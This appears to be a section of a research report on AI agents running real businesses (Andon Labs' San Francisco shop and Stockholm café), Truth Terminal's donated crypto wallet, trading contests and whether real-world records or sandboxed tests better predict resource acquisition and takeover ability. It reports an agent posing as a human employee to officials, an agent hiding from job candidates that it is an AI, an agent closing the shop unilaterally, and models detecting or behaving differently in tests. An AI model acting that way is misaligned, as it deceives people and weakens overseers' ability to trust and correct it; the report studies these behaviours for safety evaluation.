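In the spring, Luna estimated that the shop cost roughly $14,300 a month to run and brought in between $6,000 and $8,000. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports lower actual sales of around $20,000 over about five months, or $4,000 a month. Just over $60,000 of the budget remained. The AI fees also came to about $20,000, so sales barely covered them and left almost nothing for the premises, staff and stock.

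A reporter from the local news site SFGate visited in September and found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell him a soda, so he had to order it from Luna by telephone. Luna at first took the order as a request for a lollipop. Some of the shop's poor sales may come from this rule, which made buying things harder, but the lack of customers is a bigger problem.

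The shop's prices probably didn't help. By September, it was charging $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally costs $25, although Andon Labs' Axel Backlund had told Observer in the spring that Luna was good at setting prices.

The shop probably lost more than the $40,000 fall in its budget suggests. It started with $100,000, took in $20,000 in sales and had $60,000 left, so it spent about $60,000. Five months of rent comes to $37,500 and the AI fees to $20,000, which would leave only $2,500 for wages, stock, painters and everything else. That can't be enough, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills separately, unless the shop had a rent-free period. Luna estimated costs of $14,300 a month, which would mean a loss of over $50,000 in five months after counting sales.

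### What $500 a day would have to cover

Luna calculated that the shop would break even on sales of about $500 a day, according to the Ukrainian summary. Rent alone is about $250 a day. If the shop kept half of its sales revenue after paying for stock, $500 a day would just cover the rent and leave nothing for wages or other costs.

Wages change the result a lot. The opening hours on Andon Market's homepage add up to 56 a week. At an assumed $20 an hour, staffing the shop with one person throughout those hours would cost $160 a day. Subtracting rent and wages from $500 in daily sales leaves $90 for stock, electricity and the AI. Even if electricity and the AI were free, the shop would need a gross margin of at least 82% to break even, so it could spend no more than 18 cents on stock per dollar of sales.

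That margin isn't realistic for a shop that, according to one of its employees, gets many of its products from Amazon. If Luna paid the usual $25 for the book it sells at $48, its margin is only 48%, even at that high price.

At a more plausible margin of 50%, the shop would need sales of $820 a day to cover rent and one person's wages, or nearly $1,090 a day to cover the AI fees of about $133 a day as well. Its actual sales were also about $133 a day, so they would have to grow roughly eightfold to cover all three.

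The $500 could also come from Luna's estimated monthly costs of $14,300, or about $477 a day. But rent and wages would use up most of that, leaving almost nothing for stock. Either way, the agent seems to have set its target too low, and an agent that underestimates its break-even point may keep spending long after it should have changed the business or closed it.

### The agent as employer

Recruitment went fairly well. Luna rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Mona made a similar choice in Stockholm, where about 30 people, some with PhDs, applied for a job. Mona hired someone who had made coffee for four years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

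The first line of Mona's job advertisement stated that an AI was doing the hiring. Luna didn't always tell candidates that it was an AI. It told an Andon Labs employee that disclosing this would confuse people and probably put off good applicants.

But the people hired did not have to rely on an AI to pay them, because their contracts were with a company and a court could enforce them. Working for an agent with no company behind it would be much riskier, so these trials provide little evidence of how many people such an agent could recruit.

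Luna was worse at supervision. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy when the shop opened but lost track of it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged extra training (Stan, 2026, *The AI store manager fired its first human*). Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The company announced the dismissal in August.

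Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the same employee bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission. Luna then rushed to find a replacement and recommended a candidate who had missed their first interview and may not have been qualified.

The problem continued in July, when Luna was using a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee said they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded this as "no issue". etailment counts 27 late arrivals that drew no warning.

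Opening late accounts for very little of the shop's loss, however. The shop took $133 a day over an average of eight hours, or about $17 an hour, so opening 91 minutes late cost it roughly $25 in sales. Twenty-seven late openings would have cost less than $700, though customers who found the door locked might not have come back.

Labour law is a more serious weakness. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow the rules unless the workers paid attention to them. Without the company, these mistakes could lead to fines or lawsuits, or give workers a reason to report the agent to the authorities, which would be a serious problem for an AI system trying to avoid attention.

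### The Stockholm café

Mona began by analysing the lease and listing urgent tasks, including registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) summarises the company's own account of the first weeks. The café took 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, in its first 14 days.

Mona also made many expensive mistakes with supplies. It missed its main wholesaler's order deadlines five times and had to place emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. It placed ten separate orders with another supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes the company's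 description of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers.

When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it posed as an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give a human priority. This is weak evidence that an agent could get past an identity check, since Mona only had to put a name on an email. But nobody seems to have asked Mona to pose as a person, so the incident is some evidence that an agent may impersonate people when being an AI gets in the way of an ordinary business task.

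AP (2026) reported that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. In June, a screen in the café showed that 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor remained, a fall of 93.8%. This fall probably exaggerates how badly the café was trading. If the $13,000 was a refundable deposit paid from the same budget, it accounts for more than two-fifths of the original sum, and Andon Labs might eventually get it back.

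On the day of the June visit, the café had lost another 715 kronor before lunch. If it had lost that much every trading day, its remaining money would have run out after 26 days. The café was still open in November, presumably because Andon Labs had put in more money, whereas an independent business would probably have closed.

By June, Andon Labs had switched Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The barista said Mona became more controlling, checking how many boxes of everything were left and asking why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns on a day when the café had none because Mona hadn't ordered any.

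Unsold pastries were going to waste in the summer, so Mona stopped ordering pastries and all other fresh food, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). The café still had no fresh food in November. The only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, and people who came in for lunch walked out.

Some waste is normal for a profitable café. Suppose a bun costs 10 kronor and sells for 40. A café that buys ten and sells four spends 100 kronor, takes in 160 and makes a profit of 60, even though it throws six away. By cutting waste to zero, Mona also gave up the profit from buns, and probably sales of the coffee people would have bought with them.

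The café now makes fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many of those days, the AI fees equal or exceed revenue. This leaves nothing to cover milk or the baristas' wages, so the café fails the break-even condition on those days.

### Customers who come because an AI is in charge

Neither business has published figures on how many customers came out of curiosity, but two early deals at the café give some indication. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If both payments fell within the first 14 days, they made up about 27% of the café's revenue for that period. The startup was buying publicity, and an unknown café with a human manager could have provided little of it.

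The café also received the money from the coffee deal in advance, about $3.17 per drink, and still had to make those 300 drinks.

Trade has fallen steeply since then, perhaps because the novelty wore off. The café had also stopped selling most of its food and changed its model, so the fall can't show how much of the original trade came from curiosity.

Andon Market's homepage calls the shop the city's first "AI-owned boutique", though Andon Labs owns it through a subsidiary. The homepage also lists coverage in The New York Times and on NBC News, but publicity doesn't necessarily produce sales. When the clerk spoke to IEEE Spectrum, two customers had come in during the first hour of his shift, and both had taken free pins and stickers without buying anything.

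Estimates of what AI agents could earn should exclude, as far as possible, sales to customers who came out of curiosity about an AI-run shop. An agent gathering resources in secret couldn't advertise that it was an AI, and shops run openly by agents couldn't rely on novelty once there were many of them.

### An experiment or an advertisement?

The founders argue that AI-run businesses are coming whatever they do, and that a company that monitors every interaction should run them first. Lukas Petersson has described failures as information about how far away full automation is. The trials do produce this information. Nobody would have designed a café simulation to test whether an agent would stop selling food, and running the shop exposed problems with labour law that running a vending machine would not have.

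Barmann calls the shop a stunt and sees no clear purpose for it except marketing. Andon Labs does have a product to market, a platform called Pion, announced in September, that lets other people hand a business over to agents. The company has published many embarrassing failures, which is some evidence that it doesn't hide bad results, but amusing failures also attract reporters. If the company values the coverage, a $40,000 loss may be cheap advertising, so the shop's survival is no evidence that the business is viable.

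SFGate's reporter objected that humans still have to approve Luna's decisions, which is too strong, since Luna ordered the candles without anyone stopping it. The reporter also objected that the experiment's design couldn't yield proper results, which is fair if the question is whether an AI manages a shop better or worse than a person.

A Ukrainian report on the café quotes two other critics. An associate professor at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. A restaurateur thinks the trouble is that Andon Labs told Mona to run a café without giving it a proper framework. If he is right, better scaffolding might prevent many of the errors, as the compulsory price checks seem to have done in the office shop.

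### What a loss shows without a human comparison

Many shops run by people lose money in their first months, and Andon Market might have lost money under any manager. Suppose 70% of competent managers and 95% of incompetent ones would have made a loss there by September. The loss then raises the odds that Luna is incompetent by only about a third (95 divided by 70). A profit would have been much more informative, multiplying the odds that Luna is competent by six (30 divided by 5).

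Some of the mistakes are informative even without a human manager for comparison. An experienced manager would know whether the kitchen had a stove, and Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the late employee much sooner. But these errors account for only part of the losses, and it is unclear whether a good manager could have sold enough at that address to pay the rent.

To compare AI managers with human ones, Andon Labs would have to give the humans the same budget, similar premises and the same freedom to choose what to sell. It would need several shops of each kind, with managers assigned at random, because a single shop can fail for reasons unrelated to its manager, such as roadworks outside. Ten shops at Luna's estimated $14,300 a month would cost $858,000 over six months, before any sales. None of the shops could advertise whether an AI or a human was in charge,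 and all of them would have to let customers pay a clerk.

The agents would also have to use the same model throughout. Luna started with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was using Fable 5 by July, so the shop's results can't be attributed to either model alone.

A cheaper option would be to give experienced managers the information Luna had before a decision and compare their choices with Luna's. This could show whether people would have ordered fewer candles or acted sooner on lateness, but not how much more the shop would have earned. Andon Labs has done something similar with AI, replaying the dismissal scenario on seven models.

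A comparison of Luna with a human manager should count what each costs as well as what each sells. Luna's AI fees come to about $4,000 a month, probably less than a full-time manager's salary in San Francisco. If a human manager sold no more than Luna, Luna might be cheaper, depending on how many hours Andon Labs' staff spend supervising it.

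## Truth Terminal and other agents holding money online

Luna and Mona had leases, staff and company money, but neither made a profit. Truth Terminal, the chatbot on X, ran no business, and by January 2025 its wallets contained tokens with a quoted value of $43 million. Other people had given it those tokens, and its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallets. The case is therefore poor evidence that an agent can make money by investing, though it is better evidence that an agent can get people to give it money by attracting their attention.

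### Where the money came from

Ayrey, a researcher and artist, had set two Claude models talking to each other, and they produced a mock religion based on Goatse, an obscene image from the early internet. He then trained an open model, Llama 70B, on about 500 megabytes of additional text and connected it to an X account.

According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, the bot posted a list of things it wanted money for, including its own servers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who followed the account, sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) describe the payment as a grant in *Truth Terminal*.

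MDZ also reports that the bot first gave Andreessen a bitcoin address it had made up. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post before any money was lost. If MDZ is right, Truth Terminal would have lost its first large gift if Ayrey hadn't stepped in. The AI agent that ran Anthropic's office shop made a similar mistake when it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist.

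In October 2024, an anonymous person created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on pump.fun, a website where anyone can make one. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) says that Truth Terminal's posts inspired the token and that the bot soon endorsed it. GOAT's market capitalisation, the price of one token multiplied by the number in existence, passed $500 million in just over a week.

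Another X user prompted the bot to share a wallet address, and people began sending GOAT to it. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) counted about 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet on 15 October, worth roughly $635,000. About ten days later, Blockworks reported that the price had risen sixteenfold in under two weeks, giving the roughly one billion tokens in existence a market capitalisation of over $800 million. If that rise began when the tokens arrived in the wallet, they were worth only about $100,000 at the time.

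Truth Terminal's GOAT came from donors other than Andreessen, not from trading or investing his bitcoin. Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* calls it a crypto-trading bot, but it couldn't trade at the time because it couldn't sign transactions. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) more accurately says that the bot had a wallet containing GOAT and raised the coin's value by promoting it, though thousands of traders promoted it too.

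People kept sending the bot other tokens. The table combines Arkham's figures with later ones from Unchained and from Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*.

| Date | Quoted value of holdings | Main holdings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | About $656,000 | GOAT, $635,000 | Arkham |
| 24 October 2024 | About $9.4 million | GOAT, $1.4 million; other tokens, $8 million | Unchained |
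| January 2025 | $43 million | BORI, over $25 million; Fartcoin, $7.4 million | Vasileva |

By late October, GOAT made up only about 15% of the total. In January, more than half the total came from BORI, a single donated token.

### Why a wallet's quoted value can mislead

GOAT, Fartcoin and most of the others are memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes. A memecoin usually gives its owner no share in a company's profits. Its price depends largely on hype, so it can collapse when people lose interest.

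A wallet's quoted value is the number of tokens in it multiplied by the latest price. That price may come from a sale worth a few hundred dollars, so it is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay for another million tokens.

Many memecoins trade through a liquidity pool, a program that holds a stock of the token and a stock of dollars (or a currency that tracks the dollar) and swaps one for the other. In a common design, the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays constant, apart from fees. Suppose a pool contains 1 million tokens and $100,000, and a wallet contains another 4 million tokens:

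1. The price is $0.10 per token, so the wallet's quoted value is $400,000.
2. The owner sells all 4 million tokens to the pool, which now contains 5 million.
3. The product has to stay at 100 billion, so the pool keeps $20,000 (100 billion divided by 5 million).
4. The owner receives the other $80,000, a fifth of the quoted value.
5. The new price is $20,000 divided by 5 million, or $0.004 per token, which is 96% lower.

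The pool can't pay out more than the $100,000 it holds, however many tokens the owner has. Selling slowly might help, because new buyers could add dollars between sales. But when the owner of a famous wallet starts selling, other holders may rush to sell too.

Truth Terminal's holdings could lose value even when nobody sold them on its behalf. Fans searched the conversations used to train the bot, found the outline of a token called SCOOP, created the token and sent the bot a large allocation. Blockworks reported that it was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later that day.

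Ayrey faced this problem in January 2025, when he wanted to sell 15 million Fartcoin without crashing the price. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, he sold them privately to an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the market. Vasileva gives a price of $1.45 two days later, at which the tokens had a quoted value of about $22 million. Neither account includes the price the buyer paid.

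The sale shows that some of the gifts could become spendable money, but Fartcoin had an unusually active market for a memecoin. Vasileva writes that nobody could readily sell the donated tokens in the $43 million portfolio without more or less killing the projects behind them.

GOAT peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*. By August 2026, it was 99% below its high, with a market capitalisation of $14.1 million, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. The original 1.93 million tokens would have been worth about $2.6 million at the peak and about $27,000 in August 2026.

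By January 2025, Truth Terminal held around 5 million GOAT tokens, or 0.5% of the supply. If it still held them in August, they were worth about $71,000. The current value of its other tokens is harder to establish because it depends on which ones remain in the wallets and whether anyone still buys them.

A holding of that size is probably small enough to sell. Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price* put GOAT's market capitalisation at $10.2 million in June 2026 and the liquidity in its pools at about $523,000. If half of that liquidity was dollars and the pools worked like the one in the example, 5 million GOAT quoted at $51,000 would have sold for about $43,000. If every owner had sold into the same pools, they would have shared about $260,000, less than 3% of the market capitalisation. Other exchanges would have added some buyers, but GOAT's owners could not all have sold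 for a combined $10.2 million.

### Who controlled the posts and the wallet

Ayrey said in October 2024 that he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. He also said he personally owned 1.25 million GOAT, then worth $490,000, which gave him a financial interest in the bot's popularity, though he said he had not traded any of it.

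In January 2025, Ayrey set up a foundation to manage the bot's wallets and intellectual property. ChainCatcher reports that he discussed the wallets with a finance committee before the Fartcoin sale, and that part of the proceeds was used to buy more GOAT. Lawyers also looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill for tokens he might never be able to sell. The foundation, which is run by people, took over custody from Ayrey. He describes it as a short-term solution and wants the bot to eventually become an autonomous entity.

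The bot may have had some influence over spending. MDZ reports that it first used Andreessen's money to pay Ayrey $1,000 for access to an image generator, and then began posting pictures. If the bot chose this purchase, it used money to gain a new ability, a small example of why people worry about resource acquisition. Ayrey still had to set up the tool, and he could have refused.

MDZ also claims that the AI earned $66 million and can't spend any of it. The tokens were donated rather than earned, and the claim about spending doesn't fit with MDZ's own account of the $1,000 or with the later purchases of GOAT.

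It is less clear who controlled the posts. Ayrey said that Truth Terminal wrote all its own tweets and that he didn't inject messages into its prompts. But he told the Collective Intelligence Project that he selects branches of the model's output, finds the salient parts and steers towards novelty. Both statements could be true, since a person can choose among continuations without writing any of them. Ayrey doesn't say how often he selected or steered the output for posts on X.

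Human selection can greatly increase a bot's chance of posting something that goes viral. Suppose one in 20 of the bot's drafts would go viral. If it posts one at random, its chance of success is 5%. If a person who can always recognise a viral draft chooses from 20, the chance rises to about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The bot would have written every word either way, but most of its apparent talent for getting attention would depend on the person choosing.

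People also disagree about what the bot did outside X. Ayrey said it had created a website for GOAT and co-registered the domain name, but Protos says it did neither. Registering a domain is a routine task for current agents, so the dispute matters mainly because it suggests that at least some reports of the bot's independence were exaggerated.

### Persuasion as a way of gaining resources

Even if people did all the trading and paperwork, Truth Terminal could still be an early example of a dangerous ability to win human allies who supply what an AI system can't earn.

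Several parts of the story support this reading. Andreessen gave $50,000 to a chatbot he had found on social media. Ayrey said the bot was so funny that it had persuaded him to act on its behalf. A fund manager who had invested in GOAT told Unchained that its number of holders had risen from 4,000 to 40,000. The model couldn't sign transactions itself, but by 2025, according to Ayrey, its foundation could afford to hire staff, award grants and buy GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

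Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* suggests this was possible because AI products were attracting a lot of attention but too little money, and memecoins turn attention into money. People who liked the bot's posts could buy GOAT and hope to profit, so they had a reason to spread the posts. Customers of shopkeeping agents have not had this financial incentive to advertise them.

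But many of the gifts had little to do with persuasion. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard. Anyone could see what was in it, so people promoting a new token sent some there as cheap advertising to the bot's followers. They would have done the same with any equally famous wallet. By late October 2024 the wallet held over 300 kinds of token, most of them without real value.

The bot was also bad at using its influence to get resources. On 23 October, it posted that it had no personal autonomy because it had no wallet, and asked for help setting one up. Within minutes, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked whether it wanted a wallet it could control itself. The bot replied by asking what species Russell was. Armstrong repeated the offer, but Unchained's report doesn't describe the bot accepting it.

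Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog, and the price of a dog-themed memecoin called RUSSELL jumped. The bot had moved a market with a question that gained it nothing, and had ignored Armstrong's offer of what it had just asked for. It clearly had influence, but this exchange suggests it couldn't use that influence to pursue a goal. A newer model with the same audience might well have accepted the offer, which would have been much more worrying.

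The bot's support was also fragile. On 20 October, it misspelled the word "groups", and some traders took this as a sign that a human was writing the posts. GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to as low as $0.21, before recovering to $0.39. Language models do make spelling mistakes, and Ayrey said the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read X. The fall suggests that many people were paying for the idea of an independent AI, so an AI system in hiding couldn't raise money the same way.

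Truth Terminal is therefore reasonable evidence that a language model can attract large gifts under favourable conditions, but weak evidence that the model could do so again on purpose. Its success depended on a famous donor, a speculative boom and a creator willing to act for it, and many other strange chatbots must have posted on X without attracting much money.

### Trading contests and charity appeals

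Other projects have asked agents to make or raise money by their own actions. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, in which it gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. These contracts follow the price of a cryptocurrency and let traders make bets larger than their accounts. Nof1 also supplied the market data and the connection to the exchange, while the models decided what to buy or sell and how much to risk.

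Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lost heavily, with GPT-5 losing more than 60% of its money. Together, the six accounts lost over a quarter of their original $60,000.

Qwen3's gain of roughly $2,200 is tiny compared with Truth Terminal's holdings, but it came from the model's own decisions. It is still weak evidence of trading skill. If each of the six models had an even chance of finishing ahead by luck, and their results were independent, at least two would finish ahead 89% of the time. The results weren't independent, though, because all six traded in the same market over the same few weeks. Nof1 would need to run the same models many times, in rising and falling markets, to find out whether any of them could trade profitably.

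The losses are a little more informative, because a model can avoid losing 60% of its money in under three weeks just by making smaller bets, even if it can't predict prices. An agent that relied on trading to pay for its servers would have to survive bad weeks, and several of these models took risks that would soon have left them with nothing.

In spring 2025, the AI Village, a project by AI Digest, gave four agents their own computers and a shared group chat, and asked them to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. The agents raised about $2,000 in about a month. In a later round, agents competed to sell merchandise through their own online shops.

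Donations to the Village's chosen charities were gifts, like Truth Terminal's tokens, but the agents had to ask for them and had a clear target. The total was around $17 per agent per day, before the cost of running the models. The public could watch the agents and chat with them, so some donors may have given because they enjoyed the experiment. People may also give more readily to an established charity than to an AI asking for money to buy its own servers.

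Andreessen's $50,000 gift was 25 times the $2,000 that the four agents raised in total. Income from gifts seems to depend heavily on a few rich or enthusiastic people, so neither figure is a good estimate of what the next agent would receive. The merchandise round is closer to ordinary business because customers got something for their money, though novelty may have helped sales too.

### Agent wallets and payment protocols

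Truth Terminal needed Ayrey to make its payments, but developers have since built ways for software to pay directly. One is x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. A purchase works roughly as follows:

1. An agent asks a website for something, such as a market report.
2. The website replies with a request for payment, stating the price and where to send the money.
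3. The agent's software signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The website, or a service working for it, checks the payment and completes the transfer.
5. The website sends the report.

Google and a group of payment companies have introduced another protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which can handle stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies. It focuses more on proving that a person authorised a purchase. A user might sign an instruction to buy running shoes for under $100, and the seller could then check that the agent's order matched it.

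These protocols solve a practical problem for agents that already have money, but neither helps an agent find a customer or produce something worth buying. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* treats the protocols as part of a growing financial infrastructure for agents, and Qu and colleagues think they show how machines could authorise payments without human involvement.

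For the same reason, a large number of transactions isn't evidence of profit. If an agent made a million payments of one cent each, the protocol's operator could report a million transactions worth $10,000, but the agent would simply have spent $10,000. If two agents passed the same dollar back and forth 10,000 times, the total would also be $10,000, and neither would have gained anything. Companies that sell wallets or run payment networks have a reason to publish such totals, because they measure how much people use the product, but the totals don't show whether any agent meets the break-even condition.

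Claims about how well agents trade need similar care. Agents with cryptocurrency wallets appeal to people partly because they can watch prices and social media continuously and act faster than humans. Speed is an advantage in some markets, but an agent with a bad strategy will lose money faster. Agents also have to compete with conventional trading programs, which are already fast and much cheaper to run than a language model.

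There are far fewer measured results than demonstrations. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that users had begun trying agents such as OpenClaw for trading and freelance work, but they found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods in realistic environments. They also complained that researchers lacked comprehensive benchmarks that measure both revenue and operating costs. *AutoVend*, the simulation with 20 vending machines, fills part of this gap, but it doesn't use real money.

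Future wallet records may be hard to interpret even when the money is real. Qu and colleagues describe three ways an agent that copies itself could divide its income. Each copy could have an independent wallet, all the copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each could have a private wallet and pay a kind of tax into a shared one. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers will want a return.

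Suppose a copy has to keep $100 for its running costs and send half of anything above that to the shared wallet. If it has $160, it sends $30. Anyone can see that transfer on a public blockchain, but no one could tell from that record alone whether the $160 came from customers or from the developer, or whether the developer had kept a copy of the key to the supposedly private wallet.

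## Whether real-world records predict better than sandboxed tests

No AI system has taken power from humans, so nobody can check whether wallet records, shop accounts or test scores predict the ability to do it. Researchers can only study narrower questions, such as whether success in a simulated business carries over to a real one and how often each kind of evidence would be misleading.

Sandboxed tests are currently the better evidence of takeover capability, mostly because they can cover theft and self-copying and record exactly how much help an agent had. Real-world records are a better guide to how an agent copes with people who surprise it or try to cheat it. An audited surplus earned without help would probably be stronger evidence than a good test score, but none of the shop trials has produced one.

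### A simulated profit and a real loss

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a pair of vending businesses, one simulated and one real, that Andon Labs set up in early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money on average in the simulation, while the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money running the real business in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs' founders say in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that they reused almost exactly the same code for the office, replaced the simulated parts and finished in about three days. They remember the office agent as Sonnet 3.5, which would make the comparison even closer, but Anthropic says it was Sonnet 3.7 and is probably right.

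| | Simulated machine | Office shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula that responds to price, season and weather | Anthropic staff, who bargained and played tricks |
| Special requests | None | Almost anything, including tungsten cubes |
| Wholesalers | GPT-4o | Andon Labs staff |
| Scaffolding | A simple loop with notes and email | Nearly the same code, plus Slack |
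| Scoring | Average final net worth, with unsold stock at its wholesale price | The shop's net value over about a month |
| Number of runs | Five | One |

Two results with this many differences between them can't show what turned a profit into a loss. Andon Labs could have learned more by running Sonnet 3.7 in the simulation and then adding the office's features one at a time, starting with customers who ask for discounts.

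Bad luck could also explain the loss. Backlund and Petersson report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five simulated runs. The other two ended at $500 or less, so the three good runs must have averaged at least $3,360 for the overall mean to reach about $2,218. If an agent's chance of making money in any one run is 60%, a single trial will fail 40% of the time, even in an office that works exactly like the simulation.

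The scoring matters too. Only one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five simulated runs ended with more than $500 in cash, so a score based on cash would have made the other four look like failures. The office shop's most damaging purchase, a batch of metal cubes, would not have changed an agent's score in the simulation, which counts stock at the price the agent paid. The score would have fallen only as the agent sold the cubes at a loss.

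How the agents failed is more informative than the totals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst simulated run finished just $24 below its starting balance, whereas the office agent lost money on its trades by giving discounts and selling below cost. Simulated customers could not ask for discounts, so Andon Labs could not have found this weakness by running the simulation more times.

### What real people add

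In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents do in practice, because they favour tasks that researchers can specify precisely, grade automatically and run cheaply. They propose supplementing benchmarks with long, messy real-world tasks and studying a few attempts closely. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention. A single success shows that the task is possible, which is often enough for an early warning, though it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed.

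The founders of Andon Labs learned most from the office agent's Slack conversations with customers, who ordered strange items, although they had expected it to study its sales figures and stock more of the popular snacks. When the agent held a vote on a name for its new CEO, one customer claimed that Tim Cook had agreed to cast every Apple employee's vote for the customer's suggestion, and the agent credited the customer with 164,000 votes. Anthropic reports that other staff tried to buy gold bars below the market price. A designer could now add fake votes and underpriced gold to a simulation, but only because real customers thought of them first.

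Real businesses also expose mistakes in tasks that a test designer might not think to simulate. Luna, the agent running Andon Market in San Francisco, stopped using its scheduling tool, kept track of shifts in its own notes and got confused. It then closed the shop at weekends and said the team needed a rest, although it had scheduled people to work and the shop still owed rent for those days.

A real setting can let the agent choose its business, whereas Vending-Bench provides a vending machine. Andon Labs asked Bengt, an agent in its office, to make a small sum of money. Bengt signed up to TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, as both a worker and a customer, and looked for a way to profit from the difference in prices. It also tried to sell digital graphics for $100. Latent Space quotes the founders as saying that this sort of business provides no value to anyone. But the attempt is relevant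 to resource acquisition because an agent without a sponsor would have to find its own source of income.

The best reason to take real-world records seriously is that an AI system gathering resources against people's wishes would also face opponents who adapt to it. This applies most to trials in which people have something to gain by beating the agent. A bank's fraud team would be more persistent than Anthropic's staff, who were mostly having fun, and it could freeze the agent's account.

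### Whether the agent thinks it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone may be testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In all six, the probe distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use with an AUROC above 0.7. This means it would rate a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore contain information about whether they are being tested, but this doesn't prove that they act on it.

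If a model does change its behavior when it detects a test, it may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing real is at stake (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026).

The evidence is mixed on whether agents behave better or worse when they think they are in a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. The model may have become suspicious mainly when the danger was obvious, which could also explain the difference. When Andon Labs told an agent in Vending-Bench that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody, the agent behaved worse. Researchers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that agents always behave worse outside the test.

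Real customers reduce this problem but don't remove it, because an agent can mistake a real situation for a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that a test can still represent a model's normal behaviour reasonably well if the tasks that make the model suspicious also come up in ordinary use, because it will be suspicious there too.

The office machines are unusual because people tried to trick the agents several times a day at each location. Andon Labs accepts that this reduces realism somewhat, and says it may move to less hostile places if models become aware of how odd their situation is. An agent in one of those offices could reasonably, and correctly, conclude that it was in a test.

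### What a sandbox can control

A run of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours, and the longest-lasting model completed 222 simulated days. Researchers could therefore test a model five times in a few days, always from the same starting point. Andon Market took five months to produce one result, and Andon Labs changed the model during that time.

A sandbox also records all the help an agent receives, whereas a clerk in a real shop may ignore a foolish instruction without anyone recording it. Andon Labs says its staff intervened "regularly" in the office shops, which could mean once a week or ten times a day. Anyone using the shops' accounts as evidence that the agents worked independently would need to know how often staff stepped in.

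Some steps are too dangerous or unfair to test on real people. An agent in a sandbox can try to fool an identity check without deceiving a bank. In the office trials, one agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer who pretended to have $1 million, and a human reviewer stopped it. The email would have done little harm, but someone had to read it first, and that kind of supervision takes more work as an agent does more. Developers can also run sandboxed tests before deciding whether to release a model.

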